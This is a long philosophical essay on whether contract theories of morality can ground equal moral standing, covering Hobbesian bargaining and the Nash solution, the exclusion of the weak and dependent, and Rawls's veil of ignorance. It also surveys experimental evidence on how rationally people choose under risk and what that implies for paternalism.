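Contract theorists in the tradition of Hobbes treat morality as a bargain from which each party expects to gain, rather than looking for a property that makes people equals. Arneson points out that this approach escapes the Singer Problem because it does not guarantee everyone the same standing. A being receives as much consideration as it can win through threats and offers. Some readers will find this elegant, while others will object that a moral theory ought to explain equal standing.

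### Why the parties must be rational and close in power

The most complete modern theory of this kind is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's parties take no interest in one another's welfare. Each can gain from cooperation, but can gain more by breaking the rules while others keep them. Suppose two farmers each earn 50 if both respect the boundary between their fields. If only one steals, the thief gets 70 and the victim gets nothing, and if both steal, they get 20 each. Each earns 20 more by stealing, whatever the other does, so both steal and end up with 20 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism, attempts to cooperate almost inevitably lead to one.

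The parties therefore need reason both to see that a shared rule would benefit them all and to keep the rule when they could gain by breaking it. Gauthier argued that rational people would train themselves to keep agreements with others who do the same. Jean Hampton raised a difficulty for Hobbes that also applies to Gauthier: if reason leads people to break agreements before a social contract exists, why would it not lead them to break the contract too? Moehler, who also defends a Hobbesian theory, avoids Gauthier's answer because it changes the standard account of rationality.

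Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, discusses the German contractarian Peter Stemmer, who thinks a being needs interests and power as well as reason to have a place in the agreement. By reason Stemmer means the ability to control one's behaviour so that it fits the agreement. Eggers argues that this need not involve much thought, since a horse can treat people well because they feed it, and its owner can rely on that. The deciding requirement is power, the ability to do things that others want to prevent or to secure. A being that cannot direct its own behaviour has nothing reliable to offer, so on this analysis the need for reason follows from the need for power.

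Rough equality matters because someone who can take everything without risk has no reason to negotiate. Hobbes saw that equality therefore depends partly on what people will accept. His ninth law of nature, which Moehler quotes, requires people to acknowledge each other as equals even if nature made them unequal, because those who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms.

### Rational creatures too weak to resist

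In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could have no property, because they would hold their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Our relations with them would not amount to society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

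The assumption that people are rational equals combines rationality and equality, and this case separates them. The creatures can reason, but Hume denies them a claim to justice solely because they lack power. His conclusion is less harsh than it may seem, since justice in his essay mainly concerns property, and the duty of humanity could still forbid cruelty. But if their masters stopped being kind, the creatures would have no claim against them.

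Hume applied the case to animals and then, more uneasily, to people. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and that Europeans threw off even the restraints of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought this was a mistake. He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually use charm to break up the men's alliance and share in the privileges of society. Even in this more hopeful example, women gain their rights by exerting power.

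Hume derived justice from its usefulness to society rather than from a contract, but Hobbesian contract theorists reach a similar result. Eggers reports that Hobbes held that the ruler's laws determine whether a severely deformed newborn counts as human, and that where there is no government, a mother may either feed her baby or abandon it. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He distinguished these groups from the old, who have earned their care through earlier work.

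The exclusion objection also applies to a Hobbesian contract, but for a different reason. The contract excludes even people who reason perfectly well if they have nothing to offer and cannot do harm.

Several contractarians think Gauthier gave up too soon on protecting those with little bargaining power. G. R. Grice suggested in 1967 that young children lack the bargaining power to win basic rights for themselves, but that adults who care about them will insist on rules to protect them. Stemmer objected that not everyone cares about children or animals, so not everyone would agree to such rules. Eggers answers that people can strike a deal without wanting the same thing. Two neighbours can trade cherries for pears, and people who love animals could likewise offer something else in return for laws against cruelty. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) also argues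 that the theory can secure decent treatment for many animals and, in some respects, equal standing for human persons, while allowing some beings more standing than others.

These replies extend protection widely, but they make it depend on the affection of people with power, so an orphan whom nobody loves has no one to bargain for her.

### How unequal power shapes the bargain

Among people who do have something to offer, what would a rational agreement look like? In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer for two parties. Let u be the utility each party gets from the agreement and d the utility each would have without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

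(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that no party could do better without another doing worse and that parties in identical positions get the same. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten does not change the result, so the solution does not depend on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 units if they agree, and let x be Ann's share. Unless stated otherwise, each person values every unit they receive equally.

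- If neither has anything to fall back on, the product is x(100 − x). It is largest when x is 50, so they split the units equally.
- If Ann would have 40 without an agreement, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 70. Ann and Ben each gain 30, but Ann ends up with 70 and Ben with 30.
- If neither has a fallback and Ann's utility is the square root of her share, the product is √x(100 − x). It is largest when 100 − x = 2x, so Ann gets about 33 and Ben about 67.
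- If Ann could have all 100 without Ben's cooperation, there is no gain to divide, and Ben gets nothing.

Ann's square-root utility means that the first few units matter most to her. With 25 units, she already has half the utility she would get from 100, so she would take a sure 30 over a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Because she is reluctant to risk getting nothing, her bargaining position is weaker. Poor people often value the first units most, so in this model need can lower a person's share. Hume's weak creatures are in the position Ben would be in if Ann could have everything without him.

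The result does not depend much on Nash's formula. Gauthier used a different rule, which expresses each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain and makes the smaller fraction as large as possible. Under that rule, Ann still gets 50 with no fallback and 70 with a fallback of 40. With the square-root utility she gets about 38, which is more than the 33 she gets under Nash's formula but still well below half.

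Ann and Ben are fully rational, and neither deceives or threatens the other. Their unequal shares come entirely from what they bring to the negotiation. Rational agreement therefore tends to reproduce whatever inequality of power existed before it, a danger Rawls described as distribution "to each according to his threat advantage". A designer who based a machine's rules on such a bargain would copy that inequality into them.

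Gauthier tried to limit the danger with a condition adapted from Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. If Ann got her 40 by robbing Ben, the 40 does not count, and the split returns to 50/50. But if she has 40 because she is stronger or more talented, the condition does not exclude it.

Moehler goes further and requires the parties to meet everyone's basic needs, if there is enough, before bargaining power has any effect. Suppose Ann would have 70 without an agreement, and each of them needs 20 to survive. The Nash solution gives Ann 85 and Ben 15, so Ben dies. Moehler thinks that even giving Ben 20 would be too little, because the weakest would never share in the wealth that peace creates. Moehler offers no formula, but if Ben can bargain as though his 20 were already secure, only 10 units of gain remain. They split these equally, so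 Ann gets 75 and Ben gets 25.

Moehler argues that strong people would agree to this principle because nobody knows who will be stronger in future conflicts, and because people who cannot survive under the rules will take what they need by force. Both reasons presuppose rough equality. The first doesn't apply to someone who is certain of staying strong, and the second doesn't apply to someone who is unable to use force, such as a bedridden person. Moehler reduces this problem by using the principle only as a last resort, when people's shared moral beliefs have failed to resolve a conflict peacefully. A society's ordinary morality can therefore still protect people who have no power, but the principle offers them much less if the conflict is about whether they deserve protection at all.

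### "Free, equal, and independent"

Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, objects to how the whole social contract tradition describes the parties. Locke called them "free, equal, and independent", and Rawls added that they are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. Nussbaum describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and others must wash, dress and feed her. If the parties are all independent, they can consider her only after they have designed society's basic institutions for people like themselves.

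Nussbaum argues that dependence is part of the normal case, so a theorist should not treat it as an exception to be added later. Everyone begins life dependent, and many people become so again through illness, injury or old age. She cites a US government estimate from 1998 that nearly one household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. If independence is only a phase of life, a theory that assumes it leaves out part of every party's life. Assuming independence also affects the theory's conclusions, because people who never need care have no reason to decide who should provide it or what carers should receive.

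The philosopher Eva Kittay, Sesha's mother, writes about both people who need care and those who provide it. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, she argues that leading theories of justice tie dignity to independence, and so value care mainly as a way to make people more autonomous. She would start instead from relations of dependence between "unequals" and ask how both the carer and the person cared for can live well. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also credits her with the point that contract theories tend to underestimate carers' interests.

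The Nash solution shows how this can happen. Suppose two parents are dividing 100 units of money and free time. If they separated, one would have 40 units and the other would have none to spare, because they would never leave their disabled child. The solution gives the carer 30 units and the other parent 70. The carer is as rational as anyone and has plenty to contribute, but gets less because devotion to the child would leave them much worse off if they separated.

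This kind of example has led some feminists to defend Gauthier's unsentimental parties. Susan Dimock warns that if the parties' affection for others counts in the bargain, others can exploit it, and many cultures train women to put other people first. Someone who asks whether a relationship would be worth having without the affection may notice that it is unfair. This test is useful between two adults who could each manage alone, but much less so between a carer and someone like Sesha, who cannot repay the care in work or money.

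*Dependency in Justice* (2010) argues that Rawls's contract theory can accommodate modified versions of some of Kittay's proposals, enough to support much of the work of care. It also argues that her other proposals conflict with the theory and, even if added, would still leave out people who are completely dependent.

### Contracts that excluded people

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills used the idea of a social contract to criticise political arrangements rather than justify them. In *The Sexual Contract*, Pateman argued that men had in effect agreed among themselves to rule women. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argued that white people had agreed to maintain white supremacy, sometimes openly but more often tacitly. The dominant group valued its members' lives more highly, kept political power to itself, and regarded itself as more intelligent than the people it ruled. Judgements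 about who could reason therefore helped decide who counted as a party to the contract. Patricia Williams made the related point that contract law had treated white men as pure wills, and Black people and women as dependent and irrational.

A Hobbesian can condemn such agreements as irrational because women and non-white people can also benefit others and gain from cooperation, so everyone could do better if they were included. But this assumes that rulers lose more from domination than they gain. If one group can take 80 of the 100 units by force, with little loss to itself, it will never get less than 80 under the Nash solution. A moral objection to slavery should not depend on how much the masters lose by it.

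Mills also objected to theories built on an imagined just society of free and equal people. In "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005), he argued that such an idealisation leaves out the subordination that has shaped actual societies, and so makes it harder to notice. Defenders can reply that an idealisation is not a description, and that one needs a picture of a just society to recognise injustice. This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses Rawls of believing that people are in fact free and equal. It does not answer Mills completely, because the idealisation changes the conclusions. For example, parties designing a society with no history of slavery have no reason to consider reparations for it.

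Pateman and Mills disagreed about whether to keep contract theory. Pateman thinks that it by its nature permits domination. Mills wanted to keep it, but to have the parties start from existing injustice and ask how to end it. He also assumed that people are moral equals, which Hobbesian contract theorists do not.

### The veil of ignorance

Rawls addressed unequal bargaining power by placing the parties behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own circumstances. If Ann and Ben do not know which of them has the fallback of 40, neither can use it to demand 70. Suppose each has an even chance of being in either position and both have the square-root utility. A 70/30 split then gives each an expected utility of (√70 + √30) ÷ 2, or about 6.9, while an equal split gives √50, or about 7.1, so purely self-interested parties would choose the equal split.

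The veil produces that result only under certain assumptions about risk. If every unit is worth the same to its owner, both divisions are worth 50 on average, and the parties have no reason to prefer either. The University of Maryland's lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* raise the more troubling question of why a party behind the veil shouldn't gamble on being a slave-owner if slaves are few. Rawls argued that parties without reliable odds should protect themselves against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi, who gave his parties an equal chance of being anyone, concluded that they would maximise average welfare. Moehler traces the dispute to the different moral assumptions the two men built into the choice, not to a disagreement about how a rational person chooses.

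The impartiality in Rawls's argument comes from the veil of ignorance, which he designed to express the idea that people are moral equals. A theory about what equality requires can reasonably assume this, but the argument cannot persuade someone who doubts that people are equals, because such a person has no reason to choose from behind the veil.

The veil also leaves open who counts as a party to the agreement. Nussbaum notes that Rawls kept Hume's account of the conditions that make justice possible, including rough equality of power, and that he allowed the parties to know they have no serious disability. Lawrence Becker proposed that contractors set up an insurance scheme to support anyone who becomes too disabled to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that people who know they are healthy will not agree to pay the same premiums as those at greater risk. Parties who did not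 know whether they were disabled would have good reason to insure, but Rawls's veil does not hide this from them. He conceded that his theory might fail on disability and on what people owe to animals.

Rawls suggested that the parties choose on behalf of family lines. Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of a 1992 book, notes that this would protect every human, because everyone is descended from rational agents. The suggestion is also easy to justify, since the parties know that they will probably have children and care about them.

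Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, asked why the parties should not also be ignorant of their species. They would then protect every animal they might turn out to be. Carruthers concedes that people can set aside the knowledge that they are human, just as they can set aside knowledge of their sex. But he objects that contract theory understands morality as rules that rational agents construct to govern life among themselves, and that including animals abandons that idea. Regan disputes that morality is only for those who construct it, so Carruthers assumes part of what he needs to show.

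### Trustees, and where trusteeship stops

T. M. Scanlon's contract theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, holds that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It doesn't involve bargaining. A person without power can have as good a reason to reject a principle as anyone else, so Ann's fallback of 40 gives her no special claim. Hume's creatures would be full members of Scanlon's moral community because they can reason.

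Scanlon allows trustees to reject principles on behalf of beings who cannot reason. According to Elmore's *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (2021), he extends this protection to infants, who will normally develop the ability to reason, and to humans who never will, because they are born to humans. He accepts that one could also appoint trustees for animals, but prefers not to. In his view, hurting a dog is wrong because pain is bad, but it does not wrong the dog.

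Trusteeship fits Scanlon's theory more naturally than it may appear to. Elmore reports Matthew Talbert's argument that the theory already treats ordinary adults in much the same way. Its test is which principles people could reasonably reject if they thought carefully, not which they in fact reject, so somebody has to work that out on their behalf. If somebody can do this for a thoughtless adult, they can do it for Sesha, and it is then harder to explain why they should not do it for a dog. Scanlon's answer relies on human birth, which Elmore and Talbert regard as a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

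A trustee would not help a powerless party in a Hobbesian bargain. Someone who contributes nothing and can threaten nobody gets nothing under the Nash solution, however skilled the trustee is. Trustees make a difference only if the parties already accept that the interests of powerless beings matter.

Carruthers makes this point against appointing trustees for animals in Rawls's theory, and adds two more. First, the trustees would secure too much for animals. Parties behind the veil have no moral beliefs yet, so an animal's trustee has no reason to accept a lower standing for it than humans have. Second, there is no obvious limit to what could have a trustee. If dogs can have one, it is unclear why plants, micro-organisms, mountains and ancient buildings could not.

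Buildings and mountains are the easier part of this worry, because a trustee has to represent a being's point of view and a mountain has none. The Maryland notes answer that a tree can flourish or wither, so it has a good that a trustee could speak for. One could respond that nothing matters to the tree itself, and restrict trustees to beings that can feel. That limit is principled, but it would admit a very large number of animals. The limit also depends on a claim about which beings have moral standing. The parties need to settle that claim before they can appoint any trustees, so the agreement cannot be what gives those beings standing.

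Carruthers prefers to include all humans and leave out animals without appointing trustees. He argues that rational agents choosing rules would foresee two dangers in denying rights to humans who cannot reason. First, there is no sharp line between such people and others, so unscrupulous people would try to exclude more and more groups. Second, most people love their children and aged parents too much to live by rules that treat them as property. If your car blocks the only exit from a mine and would trap me there for five days, I may destroy it to get out, but nobody would accept my killing a child for the same reason.

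Whether either danger is real is a question of fact. Carruthers considers the objection that some societies have practised infanticide and remained stable and humane in other ways. The Maryland notes reply that those societies relied on traditional beliefs no longer available to us, and that many lived close to starvation. Even if the facts support Carruthers, his reason for granting these rights is problematic. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for ever with her senile grandfather, and asks whether she may use him as a dartboard. Under the rules Carruthers defends, she may not, because her grandfather has the same basic rights as anyone else. But he has those rights because withholding them from people like him would be dangerous or intolerable for rational agents. Most people would think that using him as a dartboard is wrong because of what it does to him.

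## Choice experiments on how far, and how unevenly, people depart from rational choice

Contract theorists assume that the parties to the contract reason well. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have studied how real people choose, usually by offering them gambles with stated odds and checking whether expected utility theory can explain their choices. People often depart from the theory, but researchers still disagree about how many of these departures are mistakes.

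### Gambles that no utilities can explain

The first section described Allais's lotteries, in which many people give up a chance of a larger prize to avoid a 1% risk of getting nothing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, tested a similar but simpler pair of choices. They told each group that one participant in ten would play for real money.

- A group of 77 chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45. The sure $30 attracted 78% of them.
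- A group of 81 chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Only 42% preferred the chance of $30.

The 81 people faced the same choice as the 77, except that every chance was a quarter of the size. To see why the majority answers conflict, set the utility of winning nothing at zero, which is allowed because these utilities have no natural zero point. Anyone who prefers the sure $30 must have

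u($30) > 0.8u($45)

and anyone who prefers the 20% chance of $45 must have

0.2u($45) > 0.25u($30)

Multiplying the lower line by four gives 0.8u($45) > u($30), which contradicts the upper line. Caution doesn't explain these choices, since a cautious person would choose the $30 both times. Reducing a chance from 100% to 25% matters more to people than reducing one from 80% to 20%, a pattern Tversky and Kahneman call the certainty effect.

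Different people answered the two questions, so the figures don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike and everyone followed the theory, about the same share would have preferred the $30 in both. Carelessness could account for some of the gap, because less is at stake when the chances are small, and people who answer at random pick each option half the time.

The experimenters gave another 85 people a game in two stages. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with no prize. Anyone who got through would receive either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall chances were 25% for the $30 and 20% for the $45, the same as for the group of 81, yet 74% chose the $30. Someone who makes Allais's choices can say that certainty is worth a lower average payoff. That defence doesn't work here,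 because neither option guarantees a prize and only the description has changed.

The Allais pattern is more common with some questions than others. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. The pattern tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. In some other designs, it tends to reverse.

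Independence may not be the condition that people violate most. Most theories that economists developed in response to Allais drop independence but keep completeness, transitivity and monotonicity, which rules out choosing a gamble when another gives a better chance of doing well at every level of prize. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all these conditions together, person by person. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from the conditions that the newer theories keep. This is a problem for the view that people have orderly preferences that include a taste for certainty.

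### The disease problem and prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known question concerns a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. They asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described by deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

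Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so the difference in answers is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. A machine that learned values from these answers would assign the two groups opposite attitudes to risking lives. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals among university faculty and physicians. David Mandel has argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added the word "exactly" and still found the effect.

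Tversky and Kahneman explain such choices with prospect theory, which changes expected utility theory in two ways. First, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, instead of final outcomes. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before it, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Second, people multiply these values by decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. A gamble with a chance p of outcome x and a chance q of outcome y is then worth

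π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v gives the value of a gain or loss and π gives the decision weight. In the disease problem, "saved" makes the outcomes gains, and saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so the certain option wins. "Die" makes them losses, and 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people gamble.

The theory also fits the choices between $30 and $45. Suppose winning $45 has a value of 100 and winning $30 has a value of 75, and that chances of 80%, 25% and 20% get weights of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.27. The sure $30 is then worth 75, against 70 for the 80% chance of $45. But a 25% chance of $30 is worth 22.5, against 27 for a 20% chance of $45, so the preference switches.

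The patterns extend beyond North American students. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons central to the theory, though some effects were weaker. That is an excellent record for a psychological finding. It rules out chance or an unusual sample as the explanation for the original results, but not a flaw in the questions, because asking the same questions again would reproduce the flaw.

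One further result matters for the dispute about whether these choices are errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

When the choices were presented separately, 73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. This combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which offers the same chances with $10 more to win and $10 less to lose. When the experimenters added up the amounts and offered the two combinations to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better one. People accept the rule that they should choose an option that is better whatever happens, but they can break it when they don't see that it applies.

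### Mistakes, tastes or confusing questions

Prospect theory can be understood as describing people's tastes or their errors. A policy that respects people's preferences should give losses extra weight if people really do mind losses more than they enjoy gains, but not if they have only miscalculated.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, devised a way to tell the difference. Participants put a dollar value on a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the riskless version, or "mirror", the experimenter always paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. Attitudes to risk give no reason to value a mirror at anything other than its average.

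Participants nevertheless treated the two almost identically. They undervalued sets with many full boxes and overvalued sets with few, as prospect theory predicts for lotteries. This pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who made large errors with mirrors also tended to depart furthest from the average with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a systematic mistake, caused by the difficulty of valuing complicated options.

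Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reply that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 90% chance of $25 less than a 10% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. He also explains that confusion can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts, because someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will on average say about $12.50, which is too much for a 10% chance and too little for a 90% chance.

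In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as they got feedback. The critics also relied on the median participant, but among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still leans the way prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated. However, Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants in a test of Oprea's method put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 such boxes. It is hard to treat valuations that incoherent as a measure of anything else.

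*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One question might offer $23 for sure or an 80% chance of $30. Its paired question divided both chances by five, offering a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. The certainty effect is the fall in the share of people who choose the safer option when the chances shrink. In riskless versions of the questions, people compared fixed payments they had to calculate, such as 0.8 × $30. Some participants also had to write down the chances and payments for each option, either after making all their choices or just before each one.

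| Condition | Certainty effect with risk | Same pattern without risk | Wrong choices without risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote down the details after all choices | 17 points | 14 points | 24% |
| Wrote down the details before each choice | 15 points | 6 points | 11% |
| Follow-up with Oprea's kind of display and a "no risk" reminder | 10 points | 2 points | 27% |
| Follow-up, people with no comprehension errors | 16 points | 0 points | 8% |

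When people understand that a question involves no risk, the pattern almost vanishes from the riskless choices but survives in the risky ones. This is good evidence that the certainty effect comes from more than bad arithmetic. It doesn't settle the argument about losses, because nobody in these experiments could lose money. The last column also shows that a measure of rationality can depend heavily on the test, since writing down the details first cut the rate of wrong choices by more than half.

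### Differences between people

The results of the experiments so far are mostly shares of a group. Whether people are "rational equals" also depends on whether some choose more rationally than others. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* with about 1,200 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel. According to the paper's appendix, each participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one in 25 rounds, and the exchange rate between the two colors changed from round to round. In each round, one of the two accounts would then pay out, with equal odds for each.

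The researchers tested whether a single set of preferences could explain all 25 of a person's choices, regardless of whether those choices were cautious or bold. They scored each person on an index that the economist Sydney Afriat devised.

- In one round, a budget of 100 buys blue tokens at 1 each and red tokens at 2 each. Eva buys 20 blue and 40 red. She could have had 40 blue and 20 red for 80.
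- In another round, blue tokens cost 2 and red tokens cost 1. Eva buys 40 blue and 20 red. She could have had 20 blue and 40 red for 80.

Each time, Eva pays 100 for one bundle when the other costs 80, so her choices imply that she prefers each bundle to the other. To calculate the index, one shrinks every budget by the same proportion, just enough to make the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains. If Eva had only 80 to spend in each round, the bundle she turned down would no longer be cheaper than her budget, so she scores 0.8. In effect, she wastes up to a fifth of her money. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. The Dutch average was about 0.88.

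Scores varied a great deal. Choi and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that people with high incomes and more education were more consistent than others, men more than women, and the young more than the old. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The figure hardly changed when the researchers controlled for current and past income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality.

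The link with wealth suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it can't show that inconsistent choices make people poor. Wealthier people get more practice with investments, and an unmeasured trait, such as numeracy or the habit of concentrating on tedious tasks, could improve both scores and savings. A perfect score also doesn't mean that someone chooses wisely. A person who put everything into the blue account every time would score 1, even though the red account offered a larger prize at the same odds whenever red tokens were cheaper.

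If poverty itself lowers scores, the differences are weaker evidence about people's abilities. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, found that the same Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, compared low-income Americans just before and just after payday and found no difference in reasoning or in the quality of their decisions. The shortage before payday may be too mild to matter, or the effect may be smaller than the Indian study suggests. Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues (2020), in *Cortisol Meets GARP*, studied stress by having people put a hand in ice-cold water before a test of consistency like the Dutch one. The stress did not make them less consistent.

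These results count against the claim that people are equally rational, if being rational means choosing consistently. They also make the variations objection more concrete. Defenders of the grounding claim can no longer say that differences in reasoning among ordinary adults are too small or too hard to detect to be worth discussing. But the results don't refute the view that equal standing depends on having a capacity to reason, however badly one uses it.

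### Limits on time and computation

Some psychologists and economists think the experiments measure people against the wrong standard. Herbert Simon described a shortcut called satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that qualifies. For example, a person selling a house might set a price and accept the first offer above it, without having to predict every offer she will receive.

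Gerd Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation, even when calculation takes no time or effort. One of his favourite examples is the rule of dividing savings equally among the available funds. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data, and none of the 14 consistently did better. The sophisticated methods have to estimate each fund's prospects from past returns, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of extra precision. Gigerenzer considers a rule of thumb rational if it suits the setting in which people use it.

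This is a good defence of shortcuts in general, but it doesn't cover every case. The 73% who chose the worse combination of gambles also used a sensible shortcut, taking one decision at a time, and it cost them $10 whatever happened. Casinos, lenders and others who design the setting can also choose one in which customers' rules of thumb fail.

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, turns Simon's idea into a calculation. It assumes that people use the method of deciding, h, that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of thinking:

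net value of h = expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of using h

Suppose two phone contracts differ in value by $2. A customer picks the better one 99% of the time if she compares them carefully and 85% of the time if she glances at them, so care is worth 14% of $2, or 28 cents. If the careful comparison takes two extra minutes and she values her time at $15 an hour, it costs her 50 cents, and she is better off glancing. If the contracts differed by $200, care would be worth $28, and she would be much better off comparing them carefully.

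Researchers can test the theory's prediction that people take more care when more is at stake. Critics worry that a theorist can make almost any error look rational by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. Researchers therefore need to measure that effort separately, for example by recording response times. Bernheim and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing a mistake from an "improvable" choice. A customer who glances at two contracts and picks the worse one has made no mistake if her time was worth more than the difference between them, but someone with a better calculator could still have chosen better for her.

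Even if this defence succeeds, it does not show that people are equally good at choosing. Two people can both make the best use of the time, memory and schooling they have while one still chooses much better than the other. It is hard to say why this kind of equality, like Kirby's equal relative potential, should govern how others treat them.

### From bias to paternalism

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that people who often choose badly should be steered towards better options without losing the others, a position they call libertarian paternalism. Somebody has to decide how to present the options. An employer, for example, must either enrol new staff in the pension plan unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they opt in. At one American company they discuss, changing from opting in to opting out raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. Since either rule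 will influence people, Thaler and Sunstein argue, the employer should pick the one that makes staff better off "as judged by themselves". Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013) and defends outright bans, for instance on cigarettes, when people's errors are serious enough.

Neither conclusion follows from evidence of bias without a further premise. If a choice does not reveal what is good for a person, the planner needs another way to find out. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this standard treats each person as a consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have not found such an inner agent. If a customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is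 at the front of the counter, correcting her reasoning need not reveal that she preferred fruit all along, because she may have no settled preference. Similarly, someone who pays full attention to the disease problem will notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, but she still has to decide whether to gamble.

The objection is weaker when people have misunderstood their options. The 86 people who saw the combined gambles all chose the better one, so we can say what the others would have wanted. Bernheim and colleagues therefore look first for misunderstandings. They argue that if someone knows all the consequences of sugary drinks and still wants one, no further fact could prove her wrong. The certainty effect doesn't call for correction by this test, because it was 15 points among choices where people had described the gambles accurately and only 8 points where they had not. Comparison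 with the riskless questions implied that people who show the certainty effect need help, while people's confidence in their own choices implied that those who don't show it do, so a planner could justify intervening on either group by choosing the test. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that classifying a sound choice as faulty is the more serious error, since it may lead someone to overrule that choice.

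Egalitarians have a different objection, which would apply even if planners could identify every mistake. Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism treats competent adults as unable to run their own lives, and so fails to respect their standing as free and equal citizens. Suppose a government let people who scored above 0.9 on the Dutch test manage their own pensions and put officials in charge of everyone else's. The people below the line might retire richer, and they would keep their equal worth because their good would count as much as anyone's, but they would lose their equal authority.

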